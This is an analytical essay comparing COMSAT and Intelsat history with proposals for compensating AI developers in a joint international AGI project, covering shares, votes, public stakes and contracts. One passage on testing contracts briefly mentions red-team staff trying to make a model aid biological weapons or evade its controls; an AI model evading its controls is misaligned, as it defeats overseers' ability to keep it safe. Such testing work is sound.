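AT&T could have protected its cables through its directors' votes or by buying fewer satellite circuits. Levin thought the Act dealt fairly well with the votes, but he was more worried about the buying, because a system with one dominant customer depends on that customer no matter who sits on its board. He doubted that anything except access to a second satellite system would solve this problem.

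Most of a satellite system's costs are fixed, which gives a large customer power over it. Suppose a system costs $40 million a year regardless of traffic, and customers rent 1,000 circuits. Each circuit has to bring in $40,000. If AT&T moves 500 of them to its own cables, the price of the remaining 500 has to double to $80,000, and other customers may leave too. AT&T can then cite the high price of satellite circuits as a reason to lay another cable.

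Owning part of COMSAT gave AT&T only a modest reason not to do this. AT&T kept all the profit from a cable it owned, but its shares entitled it to only 29 percent of COMSAT's profit. If it cared only about profit, it would prefer to send a call by satellite only if that earned COMSAT about 3.4 times as much as the cable would earn AT&T. The way regulators set telephone charges strengthened this preference for cables. They generally let a company earn a return on equipment it owned, but treated rent for somebody else's equipment as an expense to recover from customers, so AT&T could increase its profits by spending money on cables but not by paying rent to COMSAT.

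The FCC seems to have taken the danger seriously. When it let AT&T and its partners lay a fifth transatlantic telephone cable in 1968, it told the carriers to fill the cable and the satellites at matching rates. That condition makes sense only if the FCC suspected the carriers would otherwise favour the cable. Two years earlier, however, the FCC had ruled that COMSAT should normally sell its circuits to carriers and not directly to the businesses and agencies that used them. The carriers had argued for this rule, which put AT&T between COMSAT and many of its potential customers.

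The FCC also worried about AT&T's influence over communications within the United States. In 1970 COMSAT proposed to build domestic satellites and lease them to AT&T. The FCC's *Establishment of Domestic Communications-Satellite Facilities by Non-Governmental Entities* (1972) rejected that contract. The FCC thought it unrealistic to expect COMSAT to compete vigorously against AT&T when AT&T would be a principal source of its domestic income. AT&T had told the FCC that satellites offered no cost savings for ordinary long-distance calls. This may have been true, but AT&T also had billions of dollars in ground lines, which gave it a reason to play down satellites.

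However, AT&T's directors did not stop COMSAT from choosing high-orbit satellites, the most important technical decision of its early years, and may never have tried. AT&T was committed to large numbers of simple satellites in low orbits. The alternative was a few complex satellites about 22,300 miles up, where each one turns with the earth and stays above the same spot. Three of them can cover almost every inhabited place. COMSAT ordered its first high-orbit satellite, Early Bird, in April 1964, before the carriers had any seats on its board. By the time it chose the same kind of orbit for the global system in 1966, AT&T's directors had been on the board for well over a year.

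AT&T had also said in December 1963 that it planned to meet future transatlantic needs with satellites instead of more cables. It departed from this plan with the fifth cable, although it may have had good reasons. Cables were improving quickly. The first transatlantic telephone cable, in 1956, had 36 channels, and engineers expected a new design to provide 720 by 1966 at about a twentieth of the original cost per channel. Satellites and cables could also back each other up, as when Early Bird restored service in June 1965 after a cable failed.

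COMSAT's traffic also grew quickly. According to COMSAT News (1973), the company's staff magazine, its president told shareholders in May 1973 that it was leasing out 3,146 half-circuits (the American end of a telephone link), up from 66 at the end of 1965. That growth would have been very unlikely if the carriers had been boycotting satellites. But overseas calling was booming, and the total covers every customer, so AT&T may still have leased less than it would have if it had owned no cables.

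Overall, this is weak evidence that AT&T misused its board seats and somewhat better evidence that its buying power was a problem. The limit on directors may have worked as Congress intended, but AT&T would have been nearly as powerful a customer without owning any shares.

### How the FCC pushed AT&T out

By June 1972, according to the FCC, every major carrier that had originally bought COMSAT shares, except AT&T, had sold them. Congress had responded in 1969 by tying the number of carrier directors to the proportion of stock the carriers still held, with no seats if it fell below 8 percent. At the end of 1972 about 60 carriers held roughly 30 percent of COMSAT. AT&T alone held 29 percent, and its three nominees filled all the remaining carrier seats.

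The FCC's June 1972 order let COMSAT either serve AT&T and other carriers as a wholesaler or sell to everybody except AT&T. COMSAT objected, and in December the FCC relented. Its new order let COMSAT lease domestic satellites to AT&T and also own a third of a separate company that would serve other customers (COMSAT News, 1973). The other owners would be Lockheed, an aerospace manufacturer, and MCI, a new rival to AT&T in long-distance communications.

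In return, the FCC demanded more distance between COMSAT and AT&T. AT&T could still nominate three directors, but none could have any present or past connection to AT&T. COMSAT also had to explain how it would keep those directors out of decisions about the venture with MCI and Lockheed. The FCC said the considerations that had led Congress to encourage AT&T's ownership were "no longer controlling".

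AT&T had to sell its shares only if it wanted to use domestic satellites for services in which it faced competition. At first, it could use them only for ordinary long-distance calls, a military telephone network and private lines for the government. To add the competitive services, it had to sell its whole 29 percent within three years of starting to use domestic satellites, or present an acceptable plan for doing so. Keeping the shares might therefore exclude AT&T from a growing business, and they no longer gave it a say on the board.

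AT&T gave way within months. It said before COMSAT's annual meeting in May 1973 that it planned to sell its shares, and it let the other directors choose its three nominees. They replaced three AT&T representatives with the head of the aluminium company Alcoa, the president of a drug company, and a man who already sat on the board as a presidential appointee.

AT&T was exchanging part-ownership of COMSAT for a contract, and it still had the satellite circuits it wanted under the lease that the FCC had just approved. The shares had been useful while nobody knew what terms COMSAT would offer its customers, but by 1973 they mostly brought AT&T regulatory trouble.

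### What Intelsat's other members changed

Meanwhile COMSAT was losing control of the global system. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments or their telephone monopolies controlled the far end. COMSAT therefore had to share ownership of the satellites. In August 1964 the United States and other countries created the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium, or Intelsat, to own them jointly. Eleven participants signed on the first day, and by the end of 1972 there were 83.

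The United States dominated Intelsat at first. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and COMSAT started with 61 percent. It needed some support from other members to pass major decisions, but they could pass nothing without it. COMSAT also managed Intelsat, so one American company designed the system, bought the satellites and ran them for everybody else. Other governments accepted these terms partly because only the United States could offer launches and tested technology, and partly because the agreement was explicitly temporary.

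Negotiations for a permanent agreement began in 1969, the year Intelsat achieved worldwide coverage. By then many members had their own ground stations. The new terms came into force on 12 February 1973. Votes on Intelsat's new board of governors still depended on investment, but no member could cast more than 40 percent of them, which was about the share of investment COMSAT expected to hold. In two other bodies, one for governments and one for the organisations that had invested, each member had one vote, so COMSAT's larger investment brought no extra votes there.

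The agreement removed COMSAT as manager in stages. A Secretary General took over finance and administration at once. The governors gave the job to Santiago Astrain, a Chilean engineer who had led the working group that drafted the agreement. COMSAT kept the technical work under a contract that ran until February 1979. Its duties included negotiating Intelsat's satellite purchases, arranging launches, and planning which frequencies each ground station would use (COMSAT, 1974). By the end of 1976, it would do this work under a Director General who answered to the governors. After 1979, the Director General would contract out as much of the technical work as practical, and COMSAT would have no guaranteed role.

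The change also affected AT&T, which had no vote in Intelsat. In 1964 its 29 percent of COMSAT gave it an indirect interest of about 18 percent in the global satellites (0.29 × 0.61). With COMSAT at 40 percent, the same shares gave it less than 12 percent. COMSAT got capital back when its share fell, because Intelsat's members paid each other for adjustments in their investments. The system was also much larger and busier than in 1964, so AT&T's smaller percentage was not a straightforward loss.

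COMSAT's profits rose at first. It earned $8.2 million in the second quarter of 1973, the first full quarter under the new agreement, compared with $6.1 million a year earlier, and the first half of 1973 was the most profitable in its history. The number of half-circuits it leased had risen by 27 percent in a year. But COMSAT had lost control of Intelsat, which would matter more when the members next disagreed about prices or whose satellites to buy.

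### The price of changeable terms

AT&T owned the same number of COMSAT shares in early 1973 as in 1964, but those shares carried different rights. Congress had changed how many directors the carriers could elect. The FCC had decided whom COMSAT could sell to and who could represent AT&T on its board. Foreign governments had reduced COMSAT's votes and were taking away its job as manager. AT&T could lobby against these changes, but its shares gave it no right to stop them.

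A share in such a company is worth less than its present income suggests. Take the earlier example in which Larkfield receives 3 percent of a $2 trillion joint project. Suppose those shares pay $6 billion a year for ever. At a 10 percent discount rate they are worth $60 billion. Now suppose that in each year there is a one-in-ten chance that governments rewrite the project's terms and permanently halve the payment, which would leave the shares worth $30 billion. If V is their value before any change, then

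V = ($6 billion + 0.9V + 0.1 × $30 billion) ÷ 1.1

which gives V = $45 billion. The risk costs Larkfield a quarter of its payment on the first day, even if the governments never change anything. One chance in ten a year isn't far-fetched, given that the carriers' rights and Intelsat's constitution both changed substantially within nine years. On the other hand, neither change halved COMSAT's income.

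Governments can also have good reasons to change the terms. AT&T's seats created a conflict of interest, and removing its representatives probably made COMSAT more independent. A joint AI project might likewise find that a shareholder was using its seat to learn secrets or push for faster development. A later government is more likely to want a seat back if it gives its holder more influence, so a firm would be unwise to accept a low price for its business in exchange for a powerful seat.

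Carriers that disliked their prospects could sell their COMSAT shares, which were listed on the New York Stock Exchange from September 1964. ITT and the others left this way without needing anyone's permission. A developer that received shares it couldn't sell would lack this protection and would have to accept every later change to the project's rules.

### How far the carriers resemble AI developers

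Most of the 163 carriers gave up nothing in 1964, because they had no satellites or plans to build any and they kept their telephone and telegraph businesses. For them, buying COMSAT shares was a modest investment in a company that might lower their costs. The 159 smallest carriers paid an average of about $57,000 each.

AT&T gave up more. It had flown its own satellites and built a ground station at Andover in Maine, which it agreed to sell to COMSAT in 1965. Without the Act, it might have ended up owning the American part of the system. But even AT&T lost only a possible future business and kept its existing one. Its $58 million stake in COMSAT was less than a sixth of what it and the British Post Office planned to spend on cables over three years. An excluded AI firm would lose the activity that accounts for most of its value. The larger version of Larkfield stands to lose $700 billion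 of its $1,000 billion value.

Levin points out that the 1962 Act did not forbid others to build a satellite system. High costs, scarce radio frequencies and a lack of traffic kept them out, and AT&T couldn't have gone ahead against the government's wishes because NASA controlled the rockets. AI developers already have staff, models and access to chips, so a joint project would have to stop them from doing something they can do now. That gives them more reason to fight than AT&T had in 1962 and probably a better chance of winning, both of which would raise the acceptance price.

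The carriers have more in common with cloud companies such as Amazon and Google than with a developer like Larkfield. A joint project would probably need the cloud companies' data centres, much as COMSAT needed the carriers' traffic and customer connections. Like the carriers, the cloud companies have competing interests and would keep large businesses after a ban. COMSAT suggests that such companies might settle for a minority share and a few board seats, and might later sell the shares if they could get what they wanted through contracts. It is much weaker evidence on whether a developer would accept shares in exchange for its main business, because Congress never asked AT&T to give up its telephone business.

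## Shares in a joint AI project

Carriers bought shares in COMSAT, which needed their help. "Intelsat for AGI", a plan the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought in January 2026, would similarly let AI developers buy part of the joint project and collect a share of its profits, but without a vote.

### Who would own the project

The plan divides the project's equity into four parts.

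| Owner | Share of equity | How they get it | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | by investing | yes |
| Eight other founding members | 15% | by investing | yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | free | not specified |
| Other buyers, including companies | 23% | by buying in stages | countries only |

Countries are in good standing if they accept the project's limit on training, whether or not they join it. They would split half of their 10 percent equally and the other half by population.

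Excluded firms would have to compete for the 23 percent. MacAskill also invites China, the European Union, Taiwan and any other willing country to buy from it, along with companies worth more than $1 trillion. (His draft treaty elsewhere lets companies and individuals buy shares without mentioning a minimum size. If the $1 trillion test did apply, the larger version of Larkfield would fail it, because the ban would cut its value to $300 billion.)

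MacAskill hopes that admitting companies will raise more capital and make the plan more palatable to the private sector. Companies pay for their shares, so whether they come out ahead depends on the price. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Suppose the project needs that much and every investor pays in proportion to its equity. Countries in good standing pay nothing for their 10 percent, so the owners of the other 90 percent cover the whole cost, and the companies' 23 percent costs $256 billion.

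If the project is worth what it cost, those buyers' shares are worth $230 billion and they have lost $26 billion. If it is worth $5 trillion, their shares are worth $1,150 billion and they have gained $894 billion. A right to buy at cost could therefore be very valuable to firms that bought early. Firms that bought later would probably pay a price that already reflected the project's success.

A developer that had just lost most of its business would struggle to find the money. Anthropic and OpenAI might have about $237 billion in cash between them, but they have promised far more to their cloud and chip suppliers.

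### How much the project would have to be worth

Governments could instead give the shares away. Suppose the excluded firms lose $3 trillion between them, about two-thirds of what the four leading developers are worth, and receive the whole 23 percent free. The shares cover the loss if

0.23 × value of the project = $3 trillion

which means the project has to be worth about $13 trillion. The same sum gives the value needed for other payments.

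| What the shares have to cover | Amount | Value of project needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed loss of $3 trillion | $3.0tn | $13tn |
| Whole value of the four developers | $4.6tn | $20tn |
| 70 percent of that value, as in the Larkfield example | $3.2tn | $14tn |
| Consent, if the firms have a one-in-five chance of blocking the project | $0.64tn | $2.8tn |

At a 10 percent discount rate, a project worth $13 trillion has to earn $1.3 trillion a year forever. That is about twelve times the current combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, but only about 1 percent of the world's yearly output, and a monopoly on AGI might easily earn that much. However, the project might delay its profits by holding back its best models, and for each year of delay, those profits have to be 10 percent larger to be worth the same today.

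Free shares would also cost the founding governments money. If the 23 percent brought in nothing, the American contribution to a $1 trillion training run would rise from $578 billion to $776 billion.

Shares have one advantage over cash, which is that their value should rise and fall with the excluded firms' losses. Those losses are unknown because nobody knows what frontier AI will be worth. If it turns out to be worth ten times what investors now expect, a fixed payment will look far too small, whereas shares in the project should have risen too. If frontier AI is a disappointment, the shares will fall, but the firms will have lost less. Shares fail to track the losses only if the technology is extremely valuable and the project is too cautious to sell it.

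### What would make the shares credible

A share of the profits is worth little if the project never pays them out. COMSAT took six years to declare its first dividend, and a project that funds training runs three or ten times larger than usual could reinvest its profits for much longer. MacAskill's list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, doesn't include dividends, so the United States could apparently withhold them with its 52 percent of the votes.

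A rule requiring the project to pay out, say, a third of its profits would only partly solve this. The member governments would own most of the project and also use its models, so they might prefer cheap AI to large profits. For each $100 billion they took off prices, the holders of the 23 percent would lose $23 billion.

Firms that distrusted the project or needed cash would want to be able to sell their shares. Resale is safer because the shares carry no votes, so a hostile buyer would gain no control. But buyers would also want information about the project. Bostrom notes that the disclosures required of listed companies could reveal strategically sensitive information to competitors, and a joint project would have even more to keep secret. If secrecy lowered the share price by 25 percent, the project would have to be worth about $17 trillion, instead of $13 trillion, for the shares to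 cover a $3 trillion loss.

Existing shareholders also need protection when the project issues new shares. Suppose Larkfield owns 3 percent of a $2 trillion project, and the project raises another $1 trillion. If the new investors pay full price, Larkfield's stake falls to 2 percent of a $3 trillion project and is still worth $60 billion. If governments sell themselves the new shares at half price, Larkfield's stake falls to 1.5 percent and is worth $45 billion. A right to buy new shares on the same terms would protect Larkfield, but only if it could raise $30 billion each time. A ban on selling shares below an independent valuation would protect it without requiring it to spend anything.

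Renegotiation is the biggest danger, because permanent terms have to replace MacAskill's temporary treaty within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. If the project starts paying a steady dividend on the day AGI arrives, then at a 10 percent discount rate, 62 percent of the shares' value comes from dividends due more than five years later, under terms that nobody has written yet.

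The United States couldn't rewrite the treaty alone, since amendments need the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. This helps protect shareholders, but the founders might all agree to pay companies less. The American government has already changed the terms of its deals with companies in other industries. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), it has often taken shares in return for federal money that companies were originally meant to receive without giving up any ownership.

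### Shareholders and caution

A stake in the project would give an excluded firm a reason to want it to succeed, and so to share what it knows, help keep the model weights secure and report anyone training frontier models illegally.

Larkfield would also have reason to dislike delay. Suppose its shares are worth $60 billion and the project is considering a one-year pause before releasing a model. The pause would postpone every dividend by a year, costing Larkfield about $5.5 billion. Suppose also that releasing the model immediately carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would make the shares worthless. If Larkfield cares only about its dividends, it will favour the pause only if the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to below 1 percent. A pause that cut the chance from 10 percent to 5 percent would make almost everyone much safer but would reduce the value of Larkfield's shares.

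Few shareholders care only about dividends, and a catastrophe would affect them too. Bostrom expects shareholders' other interests to influence an AGI company more than a typical company, because its products could profoundly affect their lives. That seems right for individual investors, but a company that holds shares on behalf of its own shareholders may find it harder to put such interests first.

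The project could reduce the pressure by paying interest on dividends it postponed for safety reasons. At 10 percent interest, the pause would cost Larkfield nothing. The governments would owe the extra money instead, whether or not the pause had been worthwhile.

### Shares with and without votes

MacAskill would keep companies off the project's board to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. If companies had votes, they could matter a great deal on major decisions but would hardly matter on ordinary ones, because the United States has a majority by itself.

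Releasing a model is a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together hold 67 percent of the votes, barely enough. If Japan thought a model was unsafe and voted against its release, the other founders would probably fall just short and need votes from elsewhere, which companies that wanted their dividends sooner could supply.

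Taking away the companies' votes can also change the balance between countries. MacAskill gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, which is correct only if the voteless shares still count towards the total. If only voting shares counted, and companies had bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes. That is 67.5 percent, enough to reach any voting threshold alone, although a major decision would still need five other founders to agree.

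A compromise would let the companies vote only on changes to their own rights, such as the dividend rule or the price of new shares. Company law often gives shareholders this kind of protection when a change would hurt their class of shares in particular. The compromise would make Larkfield's stake safer without giving Larkfield any say over when a model is released. Firms could still press governments for a faster release, as they could without shares.

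### Leaving development in private companies

Bostrom's alternative, open global investment (OGI), would leave AGI development to private companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. Governments would still regulate the companies and could stop work on more advanced models until safety standards were met. But the host government, most likely the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

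Bostrom argues that incumbents would resist OGI less than a joint project, because their leaders, staff and investors would keep most of what they have. He thinks an AI company would find contract work for an international project less attractive than pursuing AGI by itself. OGI would also need little or no public money, and because it relies on existing company and property law, it could start much sooner than a project that needed a treaty.

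Shares in a joint project might also appeal to foreign investors. Bostrom calculates that a purely American government project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership. He thinks foreign governments and wealthy individuals with shares in the leading company would be less inclined to race against it or sabotage it, and would have a reason to defend it against seizure.

Under OGI, different classes of shares could separate profits from control. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. If class C made up only 1 percent of the shares and class A the rest, class C holders would still cast 91 percent of the votes.

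How much OGI would reduce the need for compensation depends on how many companies it involves. If there are several, Larkfield carries on as before and governments owe it nothing. If there is only one, governments would have to stop Larkfield's frontier work or push it into a merger, and it would have as much reason to fight as under a joint project. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions. He notes that OGI lets private investors in, unlike the original Intelsat, but MacAskill's later plan does too, so the main difference between the two plans is now who controls the research.

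*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects the main criticisms of the model. One is that governments can't be trusted to respect investors' property. China limits foreign investment and exerts a lot of control over its companies, and even the United States may not be able to make a credible promise. Bostrom replies that this makes the model less likely to happen, but no less desirable. He adds that the strong demand for American bonds suggests investors still trust the country to keep its financial commitments. This is only modestly reassuring for an AI company, because a government can pay its bondholders on time and still restrict what a developer sells, as the United States did to Anthropic in June 2026.

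Other critics object that OGI does too little about rogue AI and misuse, and doesn't work towards a pause. Bostrom thinks governments could add measures against most of these problems, but concedes that a different proposal would suit a pause better. That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a joint project mainly because it could slow down AI development.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that OGI would reward company leaders and early investors for making an existential catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that it might be bad to punish people retroactively for following the incentives they were given, though governments could tax very large gains more heavily. The same objection would apply equally to a joint project that gave its shares to excluded firms.

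### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

In 2026 the best-known proposals would have moved shares in the opposite direction, from AI companies to the public. Sam Altman suggested the idea to President Trump in early 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and outlined a formal plan for a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In July the press reported that OpenAI was offering the government 5 percent of the company, which it would donate to a public fund. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* valued that stake at $42.6 billion, and at OpenAI's November valuation it would be worth $62.5 billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, OpenAI wanted other developers to do the same, and the transfers would probably need an act of Congress.

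Senator Sanders wanted ten times as much, half of the equity in large AI companies. His US Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make them issue new shares to a public fund until it held that half, including half of each class of voting stock. A company with a billion shares would have to issue another billion and receive nothing for them. The bill covers businesses with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, including data-centre operators and chip makers. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business within 90 days. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives an estimate of $7 trillion for the fund and about $1,000 a year for each American.

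Each time a company issued more shares, it would also have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $100 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $1,100 billion, and the fund's half $550 billion. The new investors' shares are worth the $100 billion they paid, which leaves the old private shareholders with $450 billion, $50 billion less than before. An excluded firm would want the same protection for its shares in a joint project, but this would be expensive for the other owners. A firm guaranteed 5 percent would gain $50 billion every time the project raised $1 trillion.

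Trump was friendly to the general idea but never committed to a plan. In June he said of public stakes that "It would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Semafor found that most of the industry disliked both ideas and that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. When Time magazine asked him about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 1 October).

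By early December 2026, none of these proposals appears to have become law or a signed deal. Sanders's bill, which the Congressional Research Service lists as S. 4825, will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Anthropic went public in November without the US government among its main shareholders. The day after the shares began trading, Bessent said that one of the company's founders would make a large gift to Trump Accounts (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026). He didn't name the donor or the amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026). A personal gift might earn some goodwill, but it gives the government no stake in the company.

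### Giving up shares for goodwill

OpenAI presented its offer as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked more like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. The White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, which fits the investor's view, but OpenAI may have had both motives.

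Such an exchange can make financial sense for a company that fears a ban. If investors see a 20 percent chance of a ban without compensation, the larger version of Larkfield is worth $860 billion. Its shareholders break even on a gift of 5 percent if the resulting goodwill cuts the chance of a ban from 20 percent to about 13.5 percent. A gift of half the company would lose them money at those odds, because they would be left with only $500 billion even if it removed the risk completely. They would give up half only if they thought a ban was at least 71 percent likely without the gift.

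But a small stake doesn't protect a company very well. If the government owned 5 percent of Larkfield and then banned its frontier work, the government's shares would lose $35 billion in value, which is a minor sum in the federal budget. A 50 percent stake would lose $350 billion, which might make officials hesitate. So any stake a company would willingly offer is probably too small to change what the government does.

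OpenAI's experience is weak evidence in the same direction. Altman had been promoting the idea for more than a year, but OpenAI still needed the government's approval to release its best models in July 2026. Its treatment might have been worse without the offer, but there is no way to tell.

Public stakes would also reduce the compensation a government would have to pay in a later joint project. If a public fund already owned half of Larkfield, fully compensating the private shareholders would take $350 billion instead of $700 billion. Taxpayers would save $350 billion in compensation but lose the same amount on the fund's shares. A government might still find the project easier to afford, because it wouldn't have to borrow to cover a fall in the value of its shares.

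### Governments that both own and regulate

A government that owns shares in an AI company gains when the company does well, which could affect how strictly the government regulates it. Axios points out that a government stake in OpenAI would give officials a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of its models. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would want to ensure the companies never failed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposed Sanders's bill, though he acknowledged that it appealed even to some conservatives (Fortune, 2026).

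Government shares could also harm competition. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that a stake in one company would amount to a government stamp of approval. This objection is stronger against a deal with OpenAI alone than against one that covers every developer. But a government with shares in every existing developer would still have a reason to protect them from new competitors.

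Sanders's bill tries to deal with these conflicts. A seven-member commission would manage the fund, with no more than four members from one party. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies, couldn't have worked for one in the previous two years and couldn't join one for five years afterwards. They would have to publish their shareholder votes every quarter, and they couldn't use the fund to rescue a failing company. The ban on rescues answers part of Kimball's criticism, although Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money.

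Supporters also see ownership as a way to make companies behave better. Under the US Senate bill, the fund's directors would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and fair competition, among other goals, even when this hurt profits. The bill quotes Anthropic's suggestion that a sovereign wealth fund could "shape the sector's behavior". A director could object to a dangerous plan much earlier than a regulator, who usually sees a product when it is nearly finished.

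But the bill would also make the public depend on the companies' profits. It allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion if the fund is worth $7 trillion, and doesn't require the fund to sell shares to raise the money. If the fund kept all its shares, it would need $350 billion in dividends. Because it would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Anthropic currently makes about $10 billion a year. Voters who expected a yearly cheque might be unhappy with directors who delayed a profitable model, even for a good reason.

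Taxing the companies is a simpler method suggested by people who mainly want to share the gains, including Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios. A tax gives the government no votes or board seats, and it can spread the burden over every AI company instead of tying the public's gains to a few. It wouldn't completely remove the conflict of interest, because tax revenue also rises when the companies earn more.

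The same conflict would be worse in a joint project. Under MacAskill's plan, the founding governments would own two-thirds of the project, receive most of its profits and decide when its models were safe to release. The nine founders could check one another, and each would have access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. But all nine would earn more from an early release, so an outside body with no shares might better judge whether a model was ready.

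## Contracts and access for firms that lose frontier development

A developer that loses the right to train frontier models for itself can still earn money from the joint project. It could build the project's models under contract, supply data centres and chips, test models for safety, or sell products that run on them.

A development contract would change Larkfield's work least, because its researchers would go on training frontier models. Supply contracts suit firms with spare computing capacity. Larkfield could lease its data centres to the project or transfer cloud contracts it can no longer use. For a firm with commitments as large as OpenAI's $665 billion, shedding them might be worth more than any new work. But some of the computing may be in the wrong country, because MacAskill's plan for Forethought puts only half of the project's computing in the United States. MacAskill also suggests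 that governments commit in advance to buying very large numbers of chips, which would help chip makers more than developers.

Under a testing contract, Larkfield's staff would try to make a new model help with a biological weapon or evade its controls, and report the results. Testing takes many of the same skills as building models, but it is a much smaller business. A tester that also sells products based on the project's models has a reason to approve them quickly.

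A product licence would let Larkfield keep its customers. Larkfield would probably reach the project's models through an API, which lets a firm send requests to a model without holding the weights. Suppose Larkfield charges $100 for a service, pays the project $60 for the model and spends $25 on everything else, so it keeps $15. If the project raises its price by 20 percent, Larkfield keeps $3. The project has no competitors, so a right of access is worth little without a limit on the price.

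COMSAT's customers had some protection of this kind. The 1962 Act, reprinted in COMSAT's anniversary history, declared that all authorised users should have nondiscriminatory access to the satellites. The FCC later ruled that COMSAT should normally sell to carriers, which also kept it from taking the carriers' customers. A similar rule could stop a joint project from selling directly to Larkfield's customers.

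### How Intelsat bought its satellites

COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellites but hired manufacturers to build them. It negotiated the order for the first satellite, Early Bird, with the Hughes Aircraft Company before Intelsat existed. Pelton, a former manager at COMSAT and Intelsat, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that Hughes had a head start because NASA had given it about $4 million in 1961 to build three experimental satellites. Hughes also won the contract for the second series in November 1965. In June 1966 COMSAT gave the third series, six satellites for the first global system, to a rival, TRW. Hughes won the fourth series in 1968.

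Intelsat's members wanted work for their own manufacturers. In 1964 they signed a compromise, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Intelsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It was to spread contracts among members, roughly in proportion to their investment, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. The same rule applied to major subcontracts where practical. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists these contracts among the benefits of membership, "if and only if price and quality were competitive".

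At first, almost all the work stayed in the United States. The table draws on a December 1968 American position paper, filed with the United States Delegation's *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967).

| Satellites | Main contractor | Contract cost | Work outside the US | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelsat II | Hughes | $32.7m | $0.3m | 1% |
| Intelsat III | TRW | $32.4m | $2.2m | 7% |
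| Intelsat IV | Hughes | $54.8m | $19.4m | 35% |

Before the fourth satellite series, British firms had received about 1 percent of Intelsat's contract spending, although Britain's share of the investment was over 7 percent. The foreign share of contracts then rose because European firms were improving and American manufacturers were taking them on as partners. According to the position paper, there was also "considerable bending" of the best-price rule. Members had some leverage because contracts above $500,000 needed their committee's approval, and COMSAT didn't have enough votes to approve them alone.

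The United States Delegation estimated that European participation had added $4.4 million to the cost of the fourth series, about 8 percent of its price. France put the increase at about 5 percent. The United Kingdom Delegation hinted in its *Statement by the Representative of the United Kingdom in Committee IV* (1969) that the estimates came from a biased source. France and Britain both argued that Intelsat would save money in the long run by having more suppliers. France added that hard bargaining had already cut $9 million from the price of the fourth series, about twice the American estimate of the extra cost. But competition among American firms might have produced the same saving.

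Countries without a space industry were paying part of the extra cost and getting none of the work. Several wanted technical assistance in return, and France suggested funding it with a levy of 2 or 3 percent on contracts. Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973 dropped the link between contracts and investment. Its procurement article, reproduced in *Article XIII* on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, required open international tenders and awards to the bids with the best combination of quality, price and delivery. When bids tied, Intelsat had to award the contract in a way that would encourage worldwide competition.

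### Hiring one or more AI labs

MacAskill would let the project hire one lab or several. The United States would need other founders' agreement on the choice because it is a major decision. A lab might win Japan's or Germany's support by promising to open a research centre there, much as American satellite makers took on European partners. The project would therefore probably still face pressure to spread work among countries, even if the treaty didn't mention it.

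Spreading work is an expensive way to compensate firms. Suppose the project plans a $1 trillion training run and gives 35 percent of the work to labs that it wouldn't otherwise have hired. If this raises the total cost by 5 to 8 percent, as it did on Intelsat IV, the project pays an extra $50–80 billion. At a profit margin of 20 percent, those labs earn $70 billion. Paying them that $70 billion directly would cost the project about the same.

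The French argument about suppliers is a better reason to hire several labs. If a project relied on one lab for years, nobody else might be able to do the work, and that lab could then charge what it liked. However, training a model is harder to divide than building a satellite, whose antennas and solar panels can come from different factories. Each extra lab with access to the weights also gives thieves another target.

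A contract can set a fixed price or reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. Pelton explains that COMSAT bought satellites at fixed prices, whereas the Pentagon generally paid costs plus a fee for developing new weapons. A fixed price makes the contractor pay for overruns. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that one US Navy satellite programme on a cost-reimbursement contract overran by more than $80 million, or over 200 percent. But Navy auditors attributed the overrun to the mistaken belief that the design needed no new technology, so a fixed price might have ruined the contractor instead of saving the money. Frontier AI is even less predictable, and a lab with a fixed price could save money by cutting safety tests. Reimbursing research costs and paying a fixed fee on top would make more sense. Until 1979, Intelsat paid COMSAT its costs plus an annual fee for technical services.

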